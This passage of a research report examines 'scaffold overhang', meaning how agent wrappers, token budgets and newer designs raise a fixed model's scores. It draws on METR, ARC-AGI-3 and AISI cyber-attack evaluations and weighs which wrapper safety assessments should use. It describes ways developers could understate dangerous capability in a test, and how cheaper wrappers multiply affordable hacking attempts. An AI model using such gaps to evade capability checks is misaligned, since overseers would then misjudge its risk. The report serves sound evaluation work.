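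METR checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and comparing the results with those from its own wrappers, ReAct and Triframe. To allow for chance, it randomly resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been somewhat worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

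METR also checked whether the test had been unfair to the commercial wrappers. It read the logs of tasks on which they did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Opus 4.5 had a limit of 8 million tokens per task in both wrappers, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off by that point, so METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed.

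METR could still have missed a moderate advantage, because time horizons have wide margins of error. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for coding. METR doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon, but even a near doubling would matter. Codex and Claude Code are also meant for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its limited queries to a function in a script that never printed the answers. METR thought small prompt changes could moderately improve both agents.

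The critics were therefore probably wrong about these two products, at least on METR's tasks. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvement either. But even if METR's wrappers match the commercial ones, someone might still build a better one. Starace points out that METR treats the figures in its own paper on time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning wrappers for two of the models in that paper and less on the others.

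*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source wrappers on 50 command-line tasks, and the scores were similarly close. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest difference was 8 points, or four tasks, with a margin of error running from no difference to 18 points, so a test of this size cannot rule out a fairly large effect. The 15-minute limit may also have affected the scores, since ten of MiniMax's 50 runs in OpenCode ran out of time.

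Wrappers with similar totals can also perform differently on particular kinds of task. On tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of runs and the other two wrappers in 38%. All three did badly on security tasks, which most closely match the abilities that worry regulators, but each wrapper had only 12 runs on these tasks.

Other comparisons of coding agents show larger effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The model solved 45.9% of tasks in SEAL, a standard wrapper used for every model on the leaderboard, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL. However, the figures come from a software vendor's leaderboard rather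 than a controlled experiment, and the two runs may have differed in more than the wrapper.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three wrappers on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal wrapper did not shorten long histories or retry failed commands. The fullest one did both, checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. GLM-5.1 scored 13 points higher with the fullest wrapper than with the minimal one, and Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored 8.5 points higher.

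In any one wrapper, the best and worst of the three models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the wrapper often matters more than the model. But that comparison largely reflects their choice of three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and three wrappers that differed widely. If one of the models had been weak, the model could have mattered more than the wrapper. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points are more useful for studying scaffold overhang, which concerns a single model.

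### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the rule-discovery games of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard wrapper and 100% in an adapted one. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had seen an even larger gap with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the adapted wrapper differs from the standard one. The standard wrapper gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward from move to move. The adapted wrapper, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, gives the model a better memory of its own work. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets long, it replaces the history with a summary instead of relying on the model's notes. It adds no hints about the games, and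 under ARC Prize's testing policy, models get no extra tools such as code execution unless the published settings specify them.

OpenAI had identified the problem earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official wrapper discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the wrapper also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth.

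ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both wrappers at six levels of reasoning effort. Each result comes from a single run on non-public games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard wrapper | Cost | Score, adapted wrapper | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
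| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With reasoning effort set to none, the adapted wrapper beat the standard one at maximum effort by 34 points. A tester who responded to a low score in the standard wrapper by raising the effort would have scored no higher than 62.7%, because more thinking before each move did not make up for the model forgetting what came before it.

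However, The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same two settings in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%. The public games in that test are somewhat harder than the ones ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize normally expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points. Most of the 60-point difference between the two models must therefore come from the newer model.

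The technology site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize initially defended its single standard setup by arguing that company-specific settings would make comparisons unfair. It now publishes both results, labelled separately. The choice of wrapper also affects the ranking. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard wrapper with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard wrapper and 97.5% in an adapted one.

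### Why the gaps differ so much

Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct wrapper, but on SWE-bench Pro it scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the SEAL wrapper. Both comparisons used nominally the same model and Claude Code wrapper, but the baseline wrappers and the tasks differed. The size of a gap depends as much on the weaker wrapper as on the better one, and the table below lists what the weaker wrapper lacked.

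| Comparison | Lower-scoring wrapper | What the other wrapper added | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (Faisal) | Standard | Earlier reasoning and summaries of long histories | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, Level 2 (Starace) | ReAct | A search tool, a text editor, planning and checking | 14 to 28 points |
| GLM-5.1 on software repair (Zhang and colleagues) | Minimal | Shorter histories, retries, self-checks and a way to undo mistakes | 13 points |
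| MiniMax M2.5 on command-line tasks (Vats and Golev) | Goose | A different design with similar basic abilities | 8 points, possibly chance |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks (METR) | Neither clearly lower | Claude Code adds helper agents and longer instructions | None detected |

METR's baseline was strong partly because METR had matched wrappers to models. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it used those pairings. If it had swapped them, the commercial wrappers might have looked better by comparison.

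Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs, show how a badly suited baseline can inflate the gap between wrappers. The leaderboard typically runs each model in a general wrapper and in a specialist one built for the particular test. Zhang and colleagues note that, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in the specialist wrapper and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. The general wrapper makes the model write Python code for every action. A bare command-line loop of the kind described earlier scores up to 74% on the full SWE-bench Verified, so a general design can do much better. The 34-point gaps are probably due more to the poor fit between that one general wrapper and software repair than to the merits of specialist wrappers.

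Gundlach and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data for 18 models, comparing other wrappers with this general one. They similarly note that many of the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline that gave the model no tools. Most specialist wrappers raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens, and some may suit their own test too closely to work well elsewhere.

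The wrappers' effects also varied between models. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the specialist wrapper made models both more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others. The ranking changed so much that any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated. A wrapper that gets the best results from one model may therefore understate another's ability, and if a test uses one wrapper for all models, its error will vary between them.

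The type of task probably explains some of the remaining variation. A coding agent that loses track of its work can reread the files and rerun the tests, because the project is stored on the computer. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 that has forgotten why a move failed may have to try it again. Scores from wrappers that differ mainly in memory should therefore vary more in the games than in software repair.

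Test results also depend on the budget each wrapper gets. METR gave both of Opus 4.5's wrappers the same number of tokens, and Vats and Golev gave each run the same time limit. The leaderboard's wrappers could have very different budgets, so a higher score there may come partly from a larger budget. Scaffold overhang includes gains from both better wrappers and larger budgets, but a rule-maker who wants to know whether new wrappers are the danger needs to separate the two.

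### Models trained inside one wrapper

A developer can train a model to work in a particular wrapper. This training changes the weights, so it comes before the overhang begins, but it may affect which wrapper gets the best results from the released model. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and long histories summarized, and ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. The standard ARC-AGI-3 wrapper did neither, so the models were tested in conditions that differed from their training. Part of the gap in ARC-AGI-3 scores may therefore come from that mismatch rather than from clever wrapper design.

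Gundlach and colleagues suspect that something similar helps Anthropic. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic can adapt the model and the wrapper to each other, whereas an outside company can change only the wrapper and knows less about the model. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether this explains the scores.

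Other evidence suggests that the advantage is limited. METR ran two developers' models in those developers' own wrappers and found no clear gain, although GPT-5-Codex would have been a better test than GPT-5. Outsiders can also build very good wrappers. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its general-purpose wrapper, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores may not come from the same set of games, so the difference is not a reliable measure of the wrapper's effect, but the model evidently did not need a wrapper from Anthropic to play almost perfectly.

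A wrapper can also suit a model that wasn't trained in it. Zhang and colleagues describe a wrapper that its makers had tuned around one model and that scored lower with another. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could run two companies' models in both companies' wrappers. If each model gained most from its own developer's wrapper, that would be evidence of a fit. Comparing the same model before and after training in the wrapper would be a better test, but only the developer could run it.

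How much testers can discover on release day depends on how closely training ties a model to its developer's wrapper. If the tie is close, a test in that wrapper should come near the best result anyone can get. If it is not, one good wrapper could raise the scores of many models, including old ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and argue that developers may need to guard their wrappers as carefully as their weights.

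### The same score at a lower cost

Wrappers can differ far more in cost than in score. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from the general wrapper to a specialist one could cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100 in the strongest cases. They estimate that progress in running models typically cuts prices tenfold a year, so the switch would be worth about two years of progress. However, they compared the cheapest way of reaching an accuracy in each wrapper across all the models in the data. The cheapest model may have differed between wrappers, so the saving may not show the scaffold overhang for any single model.

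Vats and Golev kept the model fixed and found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn. A wrapper that resends the whole conversation every turn would normally need more than 750 tokens per turn for the instructions alone, so Goose's counter may leave out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in counting among the likely causes. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens the same way, and their usage differed by a factor of 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

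A wrapper that gets better results can also use fewer resources. ARC Prize found that, on the cases GPT-6 Astra solved in both wrappers, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. In Starace's study, the ReAct loop was usually less accurate than the plan-first wrapper, but it made more tool calls on Level 2 questions, averaging 22 per attempt across the five models compared with 6.4.

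Whether a cheaper wrapper changes a test score depends on whether the budget was holding the agent back. Suppose a new wrapper H′ achieves with one dollar what the old wrapper H achieved with λ dollars, so that

S(M, H′, b) = S(M, H, λb)

The new wrapper will score higher at the test budget b if the old wrapper's score was still rising there, but about the same if it had already levelled off. The score had levelled off in METR's trial of Claude Code, where raising the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. A version of Claude Code that needed only a quarter of the tokens would therefore barely have changed it either, but users would pay a quarter as much for the same work.

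That saving can matter to a capability threshold. In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks into 10% of the computers it attacks, at $20 per attempt. Each break-in therefore costs $200 on average, so a group with $2,000 can expect ten. A new wrapper cuts the cost of an attempt to $2 without changing the success rate. The same group can now expect 100 break-ins, but a test that gives the agent one attempt per target will show a 10% success rate with either wrapper.

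Lower costs also let people with less money attempt an attack. Someone with $50 and a single target could afford two attempts with the old wrapper and 25 with the new one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 19% to 93%. Repeated attempts on one computer often fail for the same reason, so the real increase would be smaller, but the person would still be more likely to succeed even though the measured success rate per attempt stayed at 10%.

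The saving matters most for crimes that people can repeat cheaply against many victims, such as fraud and hacking, where the price of an attempt limits how many people can take part and how many targets each can attack. It would not matter much to a government that could already afford as many attempts as it wanted, or for a plan to make a biological weapon in which laboratory work costs far more than tokens. It also would not affect whether a model meets a threshold based only on whether it can do something at all with a very large budget.

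## Whether a released model keeps gaining from newer wrappers

Scaffold overhang grows if the same weights score higher next year than anyone could make them score today. Comparing wrappers on a single date cannot show this. When ARC Prize found a large gap between two wrappers for one model, both wrappers already existed, so a more thorough test could have found the higher score then. To measure growth, someone would have to run the same weights on the same budget in the best wrapper available at release, and again in the best one available later.

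Hardly anyone has measured whether a released model keeps gaining from newer wrappers. As noted earlier, Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to estimate this. Public leaderboards don't help much either, probably because engineers lose interest in writing wrappers for a model once a better one is released.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The first broad estimate of gains after training dates from 2023. Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements on different tests, where 5 points on one may be much harder to get than 5 points on another. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p\*. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach p\*, the compute-equivalent gain is

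CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. Many of their figures are lower bounds like this one because they could only compare models with published results.

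Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5. Among those that don't change the model's weights, asking the model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests. LATS, an agent that searches over several possible solutions, had a gain above 10 on a set of short programming problems. There was too little data to calculate a gain for two other wrapper designs.

Compute-equivalent gain inflates improvements wherever extra training helps little. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds g points to a score, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(Δ/g). A 10-point improvement is then a gain of 10 when g is 10, but 10,000 when g is 2.5. This may help explain the most extreme figure in the survey, a gain of more than 3,900 from training a model to follow instructions, measured on a test of following instructions. The same training produced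 no gain on many other language tests.

The unit also leaves out the cost of running the model, which Davidson and colleagues report separately. LATS costs about 80 times as much to run as a simple prompt. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis by the research nonprofit MIRI, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times as much compute when the model is used. At that rate, an 80-fold increase would be worth a factor of about 23 in training compute, which is more than the minimum of 10 credited to LATS. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from other models and tasks, but the gain from LATS may come more from extra spending than from its design.

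None of these figures measures growth, since each compares a model with and without one enhancement. Davidson and colleagues predicted that gains would continue, because researchers keep combining enhancements and improving on earlier ones. They also noted that many enhancements work only once models are large enough. That is a reason to expect gains for future models, but it gives little reason to expect them for one already released. They left open how much all the enhancements together could add.

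### METR's four wrappers for GPT-4

An experiment that METR published in March 2024 comes closest to a direct test. METR built four wrappers of increasing complexity, which roughly retraced a year of its own work, and ran GPT-4 in them on 195 tasks such as repairing servers, building simple websites and answering research questions. The first wrapper gave the model only a command line and Python. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at each step and carried out the one that a separate reward model rated highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings.

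Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's training. In the simplest wrapper, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the version released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then changed only the wrapper, and the June version's score rose to 38%. The 30% and 38% scores each had a margin of error of 6 points either way, and the rise was not statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

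METR took this as tentative evidence that a model competently trained for agent work is hard to improve dramatically afterwards. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and it had not tried some obvious techniques. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 more on ordinary tasks than on dangerous ones, so dangerous abilities may have had more room to improve. On the other hand, METR had partly chosen tasks that agents of the time could sometimes solve, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents.

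The token budget probably had little effect on the result, since each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task and scores had levelled off by that point. More elaborate software didn't reliably help either. AutoGPT and a public version of the ReAct loop both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest wrapper with the same model.

### Larger gaps with several causes

Later studies found much larger gaps, but the wrappers they compared differed in more than age. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran 17 models in one simple wrapper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in that wrapper, compared with 62.2% in the best public wrapper known to use the model. The higher score was public in 2024, before the study came out, so the gap does not come from a newer wrapper overtaking an older one.

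The wrappers also differed in their budgets and in how closely they were tailored to the test. Pimpale and colleagues limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and did not use repeated attempts. The best public wrappers typically have larger budgets and include features designed for the test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

Pimpale and colleagues used both kinds of result to forecast scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with a simple wrapper and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%. They suggest that the gap was smaller on Cybench because engineers had put far less effort into it. If so, a small gap on a hacking test may only mean that few people have tried to build better wrappers for it.

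*ReCreate* compared five wrappers, all using GPT-4o. Of the 184 software issues that at least one wrapper solved, only 52 were solved by all five. *ReCreate* concludes that different wrappers lead the model to solve different issues. But chance could produce almost the same pattern in five runs of a single wrapper. If that wrapper always solved 48 issues and had an even chance of solving each of another 140, one run would solve 118 on average. Five runs together would solve about 184, and about 52 would be solved in every run.

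Real agents are probably less erratic than that, and a single run of such a wrapper would almost never reach 147 solved issues by luck alone. The best of the five wrappers solved that many, so it was very likely better than the others. The pooled total is much weaker evidence of what a future wrapper could do.

The only trend over several years comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model in a basic ReAct loop and the strongest model in the best outside wrapper then available. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better wrapper raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, each new model in the basic loop had failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation, so a good wrapper added about as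 much as a new generation of models.

The two lines have since moved closer together. AISI cannot tell whether wrappers now matter less, whether scores are nearing the test's maximum, or whether engineers have yet to adapt their wrappers to the latest models. The trend also does not track any single model over time. In an invented example, an old model scores 40% at release and 55% in a wrapper written two years later. By then, the newest model scores 85% in a basic wrapper and 88% in the best one. The gap on AISI's chart would have narrowed to 3 points, even though the old model had gained 15.

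### Budgets and new versions

AISI and the security company Irregular have also rerun older models on hacking tests with far larger budgets, alongside models from November 2025. The limits rose to as much as 50 million tokens per task at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Older and newer models both improved substantially. The older models' gains count as overhang in the sense used here, because nobody had retrained them. But the results don't isolate wrapper progress, because AISI added a tool that compresses long histories as well as raising the budget. A model could hardly have used 50 million tokens without some such tool.

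It is unclear how long performance keeps improving as an agent uses more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps. Performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, with no plateau in the range tested. MIRI, by contrast, found a plateau for models from every period it examined, but at larger budgets for newer models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a long attack gives an agent more to do with extra tokens.

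If AISI's pattern holds, falling prices alone will let an attacker do more with an old model. Suppose a tenfold larger budget adds 10 points to a score and the price of running the weights halves every year. The same money then buys twice as many tokens each year, which adds 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 points a year, without any change to the wrapper. The tenfold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues cite would add 10 points a year. But that figure is the fall in the price of reaching a given level of performance, which includes savings from switching to newer, cheaper models. The cost of running one fixed set of weights probably falls more slowly.

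A new version of a model can also be mistaken for overhang. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and later received a newer checkpoint (a later set of weights under the same name). According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone comparing results by name alone would see a released model improving, although its weights had changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the 33% and 62.2% comparison, also came in two versions.

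### Newer models as wrapper designers

The best argument for continued gains is that newer models can write wrappers for older ones. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked a range of models to build wrappers for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without changing its weights. The tasks were questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder received 195 questions with their answers, tested its wrapper on them and revised the code to fix mistakes, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished wrapper on the full set of 3,900 questions.

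| Who designed the wrapper | Average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|
| Nobody (plain prompt) | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| People | 93.9% |

Stronger builders mostly wrote better wrappers, and Opus 4.7 wrote better ones the longer it reasoned. A released model could therefore gain again each time a better builder appears. But in this case, people had already designed a wrapper that scored higher than every automatic one, even the best single run of those, which reached 91.2%. A tester who knew of that wrapper would have found the higher score without waiting for a better builder.

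Much of the gain also came from ordinary code. Every wrapper enforced the answer format, and just over half used fixed rules to work out some answers. On BigToM, one of the four question sets, the questions were regular enough for the best wrappers to reach 100%. Such code works with almost any model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 27 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini with a plain prompt, yet both scored about 94% in the human-designed wrapper. Real hacking or laboratory work would seldom be regular enough to solve by rules, so gains of this size may not carry over.

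The stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also gained less. Wrappers from the same five builders raised its score by 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini had less room to improve, and on two of the four question sets it did slightly worse with a wrapper than without one.

*ReCreate* tested wrappers on a more varied set of problems, covering software, data analysis, mathematics and the use of everyday apps. Claude Opus 4.5 designed the wrappers by studying records of an agent's work on at most a few dozen practice tasks, then rewriting the agent's prompts, tools and memory. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, scored 8.7 points higher on average with the new wrappers than with a human-designed one, and it did better on all 13 sets of tasks.

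This is one of the few results close to the claim at issue, because the weights were older than the model that designed the wrapper. But the wrapper was compared with a standard human design, and someone may have had a better one when GPT-4o mini came out. The quality of the designer mattered here too. The wrappers GPT-5-mini designed for itself failed to beat the human design in most of the four fields.

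Automatic search does not always find a better wrapper. A search similar to Meta-Harness, described earlier, produced no gain on command-line tasks that were not used in the search.

### Reasons to expect the gains to run out

Repeated revisions to one wrapper can soon stop improving results. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an agent behind a digital avatar for TaoLive, a livestreaming service. Its developers kept the model fixed and revised the wrapper four times, with an AI system proposing changes and a person approving them. The first revision produced almost all the gain in accuracy, raising it from 82.4% to 92.1%. The second brought accuracy to 92.6% and repaired a drop in another measure, effectiveness. The third and fourth added rules for rare cases and made one or both measures worse, so the developers went back to the second. These scores came from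 the developers' own working set, and a different team might have made further gains.

Simple wrappers have also become hard to beat. The bare command-line loop described at the start comes within a few points of highly optimized agents on SWE-bench Verified. In the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a simple wrapper trailed the best by 29 points. One likely reason for the change is that developers now train models to do what wrappers used to do, such as planning and recovering from errors. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that new models can make "shallow, surface-level scaffolding" redundant, but expected context management and fast checking of results to stay useful.

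Better training gives a reason to expect less overhang in each new generation of models, but it does not limit what wrappers can add to the models people already have. If an old model plans badly and its weights stay fixed, it may still benefit from a wrapper that plans for it.

Fixed weights might also limit how much a model can gain from newer wrappers. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out that a score with a maximum cannot keep rising by the same amount. If an agent revises its work within a fixed set of possible changes, each round must eventually add less. A new tool can enlarge that set. For instance, an agent that writes a script to run tests separately can check fixes that it could not check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the weights still set a ceiling however good the tools become, but they don't know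 how high it is. Their assumption also covers only wrappers that the model could build for itself. A wrapper written by a stronger model, with some of the answers worked out in code, could raise the score above that ceiling.

Fine-tuning offers an indirect comparison, because there is far more data on it over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score that developers could reach after fine-tuning, for a given amount of original training compute. The best scores changed little from one period to the next on four of six tests, but kept rising in mathematics. Wrappers may follow a different course, but the result is a reason not to assume that every ability improves at the same rate.

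### The debate over an "AI overhang"

In 2025, AI researchers argued online about whether leading models had a large "AI overhang" of unused abilities. Those who thought so pointed to GPT-3, because people discovered most of its known abilities only after its release. Companies now move on to the next model before they have explored the last one, so many abilities probably go unnoticed. Critics asked for examples of useful tasks that current models could do with a better setup. Supporters replied that nobody could have listed the techniques of 2025 three years earlier either.

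The sceptics thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4 because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, had already brought out most of the easily reached abilities. When models failed on difficult bugs in unfamiliar code, the cause seemed to be weak reasoning, which a wrapper can do little to fix. Very heavy spending on each task might produce results 6 to 12 months early, but it would be too expensive for most uses. Some sceptics still allowed for a larger overhang on messy tasks without a clear measure of success, where developers had done less training.

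The sceptics have the better case on coding, where METR's wrappers added little to GPT-4 and the gap between simple and elaborate wrappers has narrowed. Their case is weaker on hacking, where older models tested by AISI improved substantially with larger budgets and compressed histories. A criminal with a valuable target may well accept costs that an ordinary user would not.

One participant suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's if people got the most out of the older ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would help answer this. It would hold one model fixed and add abilities to its wrapper one at a time, recording how much each round of revision gains and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. An open-weight model would suit the experiment best, because its developer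 could not replace or withdraw the weights halfway through.

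## Which wrapper an assessment should use

The right wrapper for a test depends on the decision the score will be used for. Here a model "passes" if its score stays below the capability threshold and "fails" if it reaches it. A fail is more informative because it shows that the model can do the dangerous task in at least one setup. A pass covers only the setups that testers tried, and people with access to the model can later try others.

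A hypothetical company sells a model as a text-only assistant through a programming interface, with no tools. Its policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises. In a test without a wrapper, the model reads a description of each target and writes one attack script, which the testers run. It solves 12 of the exercises. The testers then put the same model in a common open-source loop, like the 60-line program described at the start, and it solves 55. Many of the original scripts had failed for small reasons, such as a wrong version number, and the loop let the model read the error message and try again.

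The company should treat the model as having failed, even though it doesn't sell an agent. Any customer could build the agent in an afternoon, because the loop only sends and receives text, which is the service the company offers. The score of 12 would be the relevant one only if the company could keep the model out of such loops, perhaps by offering it solely inside an app with a low daily limit on messages.

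The table compares five choices of wrapper. The company's model passes under the first two and fails under the others.

| Wrapper in the test | What a pass shows | Cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model stays below the threshold when it has no tools and gets no feedback | Very low | Sell the model without tools and leave the loop to customers |
| The one the developer will ship | Ordinary use of the product stays below the threshold | Low, because the wrapper already exists | Pass with a weak wrapper and upgrade it later |
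| The strongest available | None of the wrappers tried reaches the threshold on the test budget | Setup and repeated runs for several wrappers | Keep its own best wrapper out of the test |
| The strongest a defined adversary could build | That adversary could not reach the threshold at the time | A skilled team for weeks or months | Describe an adversary weaker than the real ones |
| One that nobody has built yet | The model stays below the threshold if a forecast of future wrappers is right | Little extra testing, but limits on models that may never become dangerous | Choose a forecast of slow progress |

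### No wrapper

Testers can leave out the wrapper by asking the finished model for a single reply, or by measuring how well the model predicted text before its developer trained it to be an assistant. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the second method in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a basis for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Over N tokens,

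loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that neither said where the first limit should be or who would check it.

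A tester cannot understate this measure by picking a poor wrapper, and it has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become too easy. It can also give early warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

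Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table shows the consequence for four OpenAI models, using figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply. The capability index measures what the finished models can do.

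| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

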